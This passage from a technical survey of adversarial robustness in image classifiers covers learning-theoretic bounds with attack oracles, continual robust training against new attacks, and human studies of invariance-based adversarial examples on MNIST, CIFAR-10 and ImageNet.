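The learner already knows both examples, so more data can't help. It learns little more from each oracle answer than whether the hidden cut lies left or right of its guess. On 1,023 points, the proof shows that the learner needs at least about five queries in the worst case, while a learner who keeps halving the possibilities needs at most ten corrections. For hypothesis classes in general, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the Littlestone dimension. Still, no fixed number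 of queries is always enough when that dimension is infinite.

On the real line, the opponent can always find another point between any two, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite although the VC dimension is still 1. No fixed number of attacks is always enough to find the hidden cut. A learner who knew the perturbation set could choose the right cut immediately.

The difficulty arises because the two ranges of altered points can meet exactly. If the examples are at −3 and 3 and a gap of 0.001 separates the ranges, repeated halving finds a cut inside the gap after at most 12 corrections. A finite number of attacks can therefore be enough for a particular perturbation set, but that number can't be predicted without knowing the size of the gap.

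### Attackers that miss errors or change their methods

With an imperfect attacker, the learner can keep updating until one rule survives a long run of attacks. Suppose it requires a run of 500. A rule that fails against at least 1% of attacks has at most about a 0.7% chance of surviving that long. If the Littlestone dimension is 10, the learner tries at most 11 rules, so the chance that it accepts such a rule is at most about 7%.

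This guarantee covers only the attacker used in training. A stronger attacker may find errors the first one missed, just as PGD defeated the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM. It also fails to hold if the same attacker changes methods after training, because the classifier can no longer adapt.

The live-attacker model allows for such changes, since the online learner's limit on mistakes holds for any sequence of inputs. In the example with 1,023 points, all attackers together can succeed at most ten times, however often they change methods. But those successes could occur at any time, and the last could come after years without any. The limit also depends on the defender noticing each success, finding the correct label and updating the classifier, and on some rule in the hypothesis class withstanding all the attacks.

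*Robust Online Learning* (2026) studies a harder version in which an adversary also chooses the clean inputs and their labels. It finds that a quantity resembling the Littlestone dimension controls the number of mistakes. It also considers learners that have only a prior belief about the allowed changes.

### When the learner knows part of the answer

A defender may expect small l2 changes without knowing their maximum size. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies learners who have a list of candidate perturbation sets that includes the true one.

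Learning is easiest when the candidate sets are nested, as with l2 changes of every possible budget. The learner can choose the largest set for which some rule makes no errors on the training data, because that rule also withstands every smaller set. With a positive point at 2 and a negative one at 5, for instance, a cut at 3.5 withstands any change smaller than 1.5. In this nested case, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning, even without an oracle, if some rule has no robust error under the true set. If no such rule exists, clean examples alone may not be enough, but a perfect oracle still makes learning possible.

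A perfect oracle also helps when the list combines several nested lists, such as one for each of four distance measures. The learner trains a rule for each measure and uses the oracle to choose among them. But if points on the left and right of the real line have separate, unknown budgets, the hidden-cut problem returns, and even a perfect oracle isn't enough.

Allowing the classifier to abstain on altered inputs solves that problem. With examples at −3 and 3, it can answer "positive" up to −3, "negative" from 3 onwards, and abstain in between. An attacker who moves either example by less than 6 can cause an abstention but never a wrong answer. This agrees with Tramèr's theorem about detectors, since a classifier that never abstains can put its cut at 0 and withstand changes half as large.

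Lechner and colleagues extend this approach to every possible perturbation set. Their classifier labels an image only when all the rules that fit the training data agree on the label, and otherwise abstains. The proof requires that rules which agree on nearly all the data can disagree only in a small region. A family of networks flexible enough to mislabel any single image while agreeing on the rest doesn't meet this condition. An attacker could also make the system useless by causing it to abstain on every altered image.

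### Updating a network as attacks appear

A defender often learns about a new attack after deploying a classifier. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies defenders who have limited time to respond. The network must be somewhat robust when a new attack appears and meet a higher standard by the deadline. The paper's method, continual robust training, starts with 100 passes through the training images and uses ten for each later update.

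The experiments began with l2 changes, then introduced StAdv, l-infinity and ReColorAdv attacks in turn. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, when each update used only the newest attack. The last column gives the union accuracy for all four attacks.

| Latest training attack | l2 | StAdv | l-infinity | ReColorAdv | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
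| StAdv | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| l-infinity | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| ReColorAdv | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |

The network lost most of its robustness to StAdv as soon as it trained on l-infinity changes. By the end, its accuracy under StAdv was only 1.8 points higher than before it trained on that attack. Training on the newest attack alone doesn't preserve what the network learned before. CycleRobust avoids this forgetting because its online learner takes account of every earlier correction.

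One remedy is to include earlier attacks in each update. Dai and colleagues also add a penalty, λ · max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖, where h gives the class scores and the maximum is over allowed changes to x. They prove that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is at most

M · (average largest movement under attack 1 + average largest movement under attack 2) + D

Here "movement" is the distance between the scores for the clean and altered images, M limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D allows for sampling error. The scores for two altered versions of an image can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the clean scores. Unlike the 2022 bound for unforeseen attacks, this one doesn't require one perturbation set to contain the other, but both depend on movement that a defender can't measure for an undiscovered attack.

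The next table compares methods after all three updates. Accuracy is again in per cent, and the time is for the last update.

| Attacks used in each update | Clean | StAdv | All four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 90.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Newest only, with penalty | 90.5 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 4.2 |
| One known attack per batch | 86.6 | 44.8 | 29.4 | 2.3 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 87.6 | 58.5 | 34.9 | 3.4 |
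| Worst known attack for each image | 83.6 | 57.5 | 36.0 | 8.5 |

Including earlier attacks helped more than the penalty, and combining the two performed nearly as well as the slowest method in much less time. The penalty nearly doubled the initial training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours.

Much of the benefit came before any update. With the penalty, the network trained only on l2 changes withstood all four attacks on 31.3% of images, compared with 1.2% without it. Three updates with one known attack per batch raised the share to 34.9%. The first update, for StAdv, temporarily lowered it to 15.3%, mainly because accuracy under l-infinity attacks fell from 34.0% to 15.4%. An update for one attack can therefore make the network more vulnerable to another that the defender hasn't yet discovered.

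Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image reached 37.4%, but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole sequence with the penalty. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than updating. The penalty's benefit shrinks when the test includes more attacks. Of ten CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on a single kind of attack with or without a penalty, none classified more than 8.4% of images correctly under all 12 test attacks.

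Dai and colleagues assume that the defender finds out about each new attack. This assumption is reasonable when researchers publish the attack, but an attacker may keep a successful method secret. Dai and colleagues suggest that defenders would then need a monitoring system that detects new attacks and recreates them for training.

### A limit for random bit strings

Many of the guarantees above assume that some rule withstands every allowed change. For random bit strings, a classifier with even a small error rate falls well short of that. For large n, an attacker can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50% by changing at most about 1.17√n of the n bits. For strings of 10,000 bits, this gives the 117 flipped bits that Diochnos and colleagues found.

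The classifier's errors are hardest to reach when they are packed together, for example in the strings with the fewest ones. A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and about 1% of strings have fewer than 4,884. Suppose the classifier errs on that 1%. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, and changing at most about 117 ones to zeros turns any of them into a string the classifier gets wrong. An isoperimetric inequality, a result about how quickly a region grows when nearby points are added, shows that no other arrangement of the same number of errors leaves more strings out of reach of that many changes.

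This limit applies even if the learner knows the perturbation set and has unlimited data. As strings get longer, it becomes a smaller share of the input, falling from 1.2% for 10,000 bits to 0.12% (about 1,170 bits) for a million bits.

Diochnos and colleagues caution that their bounds don't cover image data. In their model every string is equally likely, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often similar.

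## When the true class changes and the prediction does not

Robust accuracy compares the prediction on an altered image with the label of the original. This comparison is fair only if the alteration doesn't change the true class, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls a "subtle underlying assumption" of the usual approach. Several groups have tested this assumption by altering images within a perturbation budget and asking people what they see.

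### Ignoring changes that matter

In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true class changes but the classifier's prediction stays the same. An ordinary adversarial example shows that a classifier is too sensitive, because its prediction changes although the true class doesn't. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) produced invariance-based examples with an invertible network, which can reconstruct an image from its internal values. The method combines the class scores of one image with all the other internal values of a second, then runs the network backwards. The resulting image looks like the second but gets the class scores of the first. The method doesn't limit the size of the change, so these images provide little evidence about robustness within a perturbation budget.

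Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argue in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that defending against small changes can make this problem worse. For example, an MNIST classifier might first turn every pixel value below 0.5 into 0 and every other value into 1. It will be very robust to small l-infinity changes, because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and rarely cross the threshold. But grey strokes just below 0.5 can turn a 1 into a 4, and the threshold erases them. Jacobsen and colleagues show two images that people see as a one and a four but that are identical after thresholding, so the classifier has to give them the same label. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks had learned a similar filter during training, with a threshold of 0.3.

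A nearly perfect classifier can have both weaknesses on different inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues study an artificial problem with 500 dimensions, in which the two classes are spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. One classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. It labels almost all test points correctly. An attacker can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only those ten coordinates, without changing the prediction. The attacker can also move a point along the surface of the outer sphere until the classifier assigns it to the inner one. A test with ordinary adversarial examples would find only the second fault.

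### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the problem on MNIST, the only image collection on which networks already resisted fairly large changes. They altered 100 random test digits without using any of the classifiers they planned to test:

1. Take the training images of other digits and try rotating, shifting, shearing and resizing them slightly.
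2. Choose the version closest to the test digit.
3. Change the test digit towards it, within the budget.

For l-infinity changes, the third step moves each pixel value by up to 0.3 or 0.4. For l0 changes, which are measured by the number of pixels altered, it sorts the differing pixels into clusters and keeps only the clusters needed to make a convincing new digit. Changing 20 of the 784 pixels in one image turned a 3 into a 5, and successful l0 changes averaged about 26 pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit on changes.

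Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, 50 of which were unaltered. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. The table shows the percentage of altered digits that people saw as a different digit.

| Change | Altered by the procedure | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 55 | – |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

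The paper counts a digit as changed if at least 70% of people gave it the same new label. For l0 changes, it lists 55 digits that changed, 34 that kept their label and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 digits. Jacobsen and colleagues, describing what seems to be the same study, give 48 changed digits instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. The 55 probably includes every digit whose most common label was new, even if fewer than 70% of people chose it.

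### Robust networks keep the old label

Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often networks agreed with people on the digits that had changed class. The table compares this agreement with accuracy under ordinary attacks, both in per cent. The Binary-ABS defence applies a threshold to the image, as in the example of the 1 and the 4.

| Network | Accuracy under attack, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Accuracy under attack, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
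|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 33 | 0 | 51 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 0 | 60 | 8 |
| Trained on PGD at 0.3 | 92 | 0 | 7 | 16 |

Only 21 digits changed class at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, so these percentages are rough. The gap also depends on which undefended network is used. The one in this table matched people's labels on 80% of the successful l0 changes, compared with 27% to 58% for five defended networks. In Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier version, the undefended network matched people's labels on 54% of the l0 changes and none of the l-infinity ones, no better than several of the defences.

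A better-controlled experiment used one architecture and varied only the budget in PGD training. As the budget grew, the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits. The network trained with a budget of 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, yet it already agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

The clearest case is a network with a certificate proving that it keeps the correct label on 87% of test digits under every l-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the procedure had altered by that amount, the network's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-altered digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

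The proof correctly shows that the prediction stays the same, h(x') = h(x), which meets the matching objective. But on these digits the true class has changed from c(x) to c(x'), so a prediction that was right on the original is wrong on the altered digit. Robust accuracy still counts that prediction as a success, and only the error-region definition counts it as an error.

### Why no single budget works

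Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different true class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : c(x + δ) is a class other than c(x) }

Changes that merely make the image unrecognisable don't count. If every harmless change were smaller than ε*(x), a budget just below ε*(x) would cover all of them and nothing else. But the usual distances don't order changes in this way. Jacobsen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball with two alterations. One is almost invisible and has an l2 length of 24.3. The other replaces the ball with a strawberry and has a length of 23.2. (They admit that the example is slightly ambiguous, because the photograph contains two objects.)

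A network that is robust within a budget below 24.3 may still misclassify the invisibly changed image, because the budget excludes that change. But a budget of 24.3 or more includes the strawberry, which the network must then classify as a tennis ball. The same conflict arises for any image that has a harmless change larger than ε*(x).

A better distance would reduce the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With a perfect distance, any image would be closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone could then classify a new image by storing one example per class and choosing the nearest. LPIPS may match human sight better than l2, but it can't remove the conflict unless it also solves classification.

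### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

A network that ignores meaningful changes can still do well on unaltered MNIST digits, because they are tidy and centred and few resemble the altered ones. Some features therefore predict the label in MNIST without defining the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and survives l-infinity changes of 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with two main features. The first defines the true class and equals +0.5 or −0.5. The second equals +1 or −1 and is only correlated with the class. Their signs might match 95.5% of the time in a cleaned-up dataset, compared with 50.5% in the wider world. An l-infinity change of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature would therefore have a robust accuracy of 95.5% on the dataset, even though an attacker could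 change the true class of every input without changing the prediction.

Training on rotated and shifted digits makes such shortcuts less useful. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained against large l-infinity changes still agreed less often than an undefended network.

### Photographs

The effect mostly, but not entirely, disappears on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget for colour photographs, 8/255, which is about a tenth of the MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 attacked images from the 10,000-image test set to be invalid. About 280 of these (39%) clearly showed an object of another class, and on these, most human raters chose the same wrong class as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

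On those 280 images, the network's prediction changed along with people's, so they aren't invariance-based adversarial examples. They show the opposite scoring error, because the benchmark marked the network wrong for giving the same answer as people instead of the original label. A network that kept predicting the original label would have scored higher.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a larger test with ImageNet photographs. They used networks to design changes with an l2 size of up to 30, at which random noise hardly affects people's answers. Online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. Changes designed with an ordinary network had very little effect on people. But changes designed with an adversarially trained network led them to choose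 a different category about 90% of the time. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular new category, they chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

An l2 length of 30 is about five times the maximum that the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows, so the result doesn't show that this budget is too large. It does show, though, that random noise is a poor way to find out when people's answers change. People still needed changes about twice as large as a comparable robust network did to be affected to the same degree.

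### Do robust classifiers categorise as people do?

Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that robust networks and people respond to some of the same features. Reznik and colleagues looked for images on which the two disagree. They took every pair of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and gave the two networks in each pair different target classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched through an image generator's inputs to find a picture that each network classified as its own target with high confidence. The search used only the networks' outputs, so gradient masking could not affect it.

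The researchers selected 1,008 pictures, and 60 participants judged 168 each. For every picture, participants chose between the two target classes and rated their confidence. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four networks, each tested on the pictures aimed at it, predicted a person's answer 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

The average agreement across the four networks had to be about 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and so exactly one of them matched each participant. The experiment could still have found a network that people usually agreed with, but none of the four stood out. In simulations where one network's preferences matched people's, that network reached about 86% agreement.

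The comparison is fairer with seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people more often.

The paper's title claims that robustness does not entail human-aligned categorisation, and the results support this for networks trained at 4/255. They don't show that the networks fail within that budget, because the generated pictures don't have to be close to any photograph. They also don't show that adversarial training reduces agreement with people, since the study tested no ordinary networks. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary network classified a picture differently. The 67.3% figure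 comes from pictures chosen to cause disagreement, so it isn't an estimate for everyday photographs.

### Choosing a budget

Keeping the budget small avoids most invariance-based examples, but it also excludes larger changes that fool a network but not a person. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, 2022) studied this on CIFAR-10, where some changes of 16/255 alter the true class and others don't. Raising the budget in ordinary PGD training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%. They attribute such losses to conflicting training targets, as when a network is trained to label an image "frog" even though it already looks partly like a deer.

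Their method treats the two kinds of change differently once the training budget exceeds 12/255. Half of the training steps use an attack with an LPIPS penalty, which favours changes that people would overlook, and train the network to keep its prediction. The other half use an ordinary attack, which is more likely to alter the class. For those images, the training target mixes the network's predictions on the clean image and on a strongly altered one, so the prediction may partly change.

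With a larger network, this raised accuracy over a strong earlier method from 56.17% to 58.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and from 30.87% to 35.31% under gradient-free attacks at 16/255. Clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. Addepalli and colleagues used gradient-free attacks at the larger budget because gradients from a robust network tend to turn an image into one of another class. The network's own predictions stood in for human labels on the altered images, so the gains don't establish that the network agrees more closely with people. A few months later, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no existing method improved robustness to invariance-based examples while preserving robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

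A budget could also vary from image to image. Addepalli and colleagues found that high-contrast pictures kept their class under larger changes than low-contrast ones, though they judged this by looking at examples. Jacobsen and colleagues noticed that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, which is another reason not to use one budget for a whole dataset. Contrast is easy to measure before an attack, but a budget based on it would still not work for the tennis ball, because the harmless change to that image is larger than the harmful one.

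Human labels can't easily show that a budget is small enough, although they can show that it is too large. With a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, the automatic procedure changed the class of 37% of digits, while a person with an image editor changed 88%. A defender who tried only the automatic procedure would have greatly underestimated how many digits can change class within that budget.
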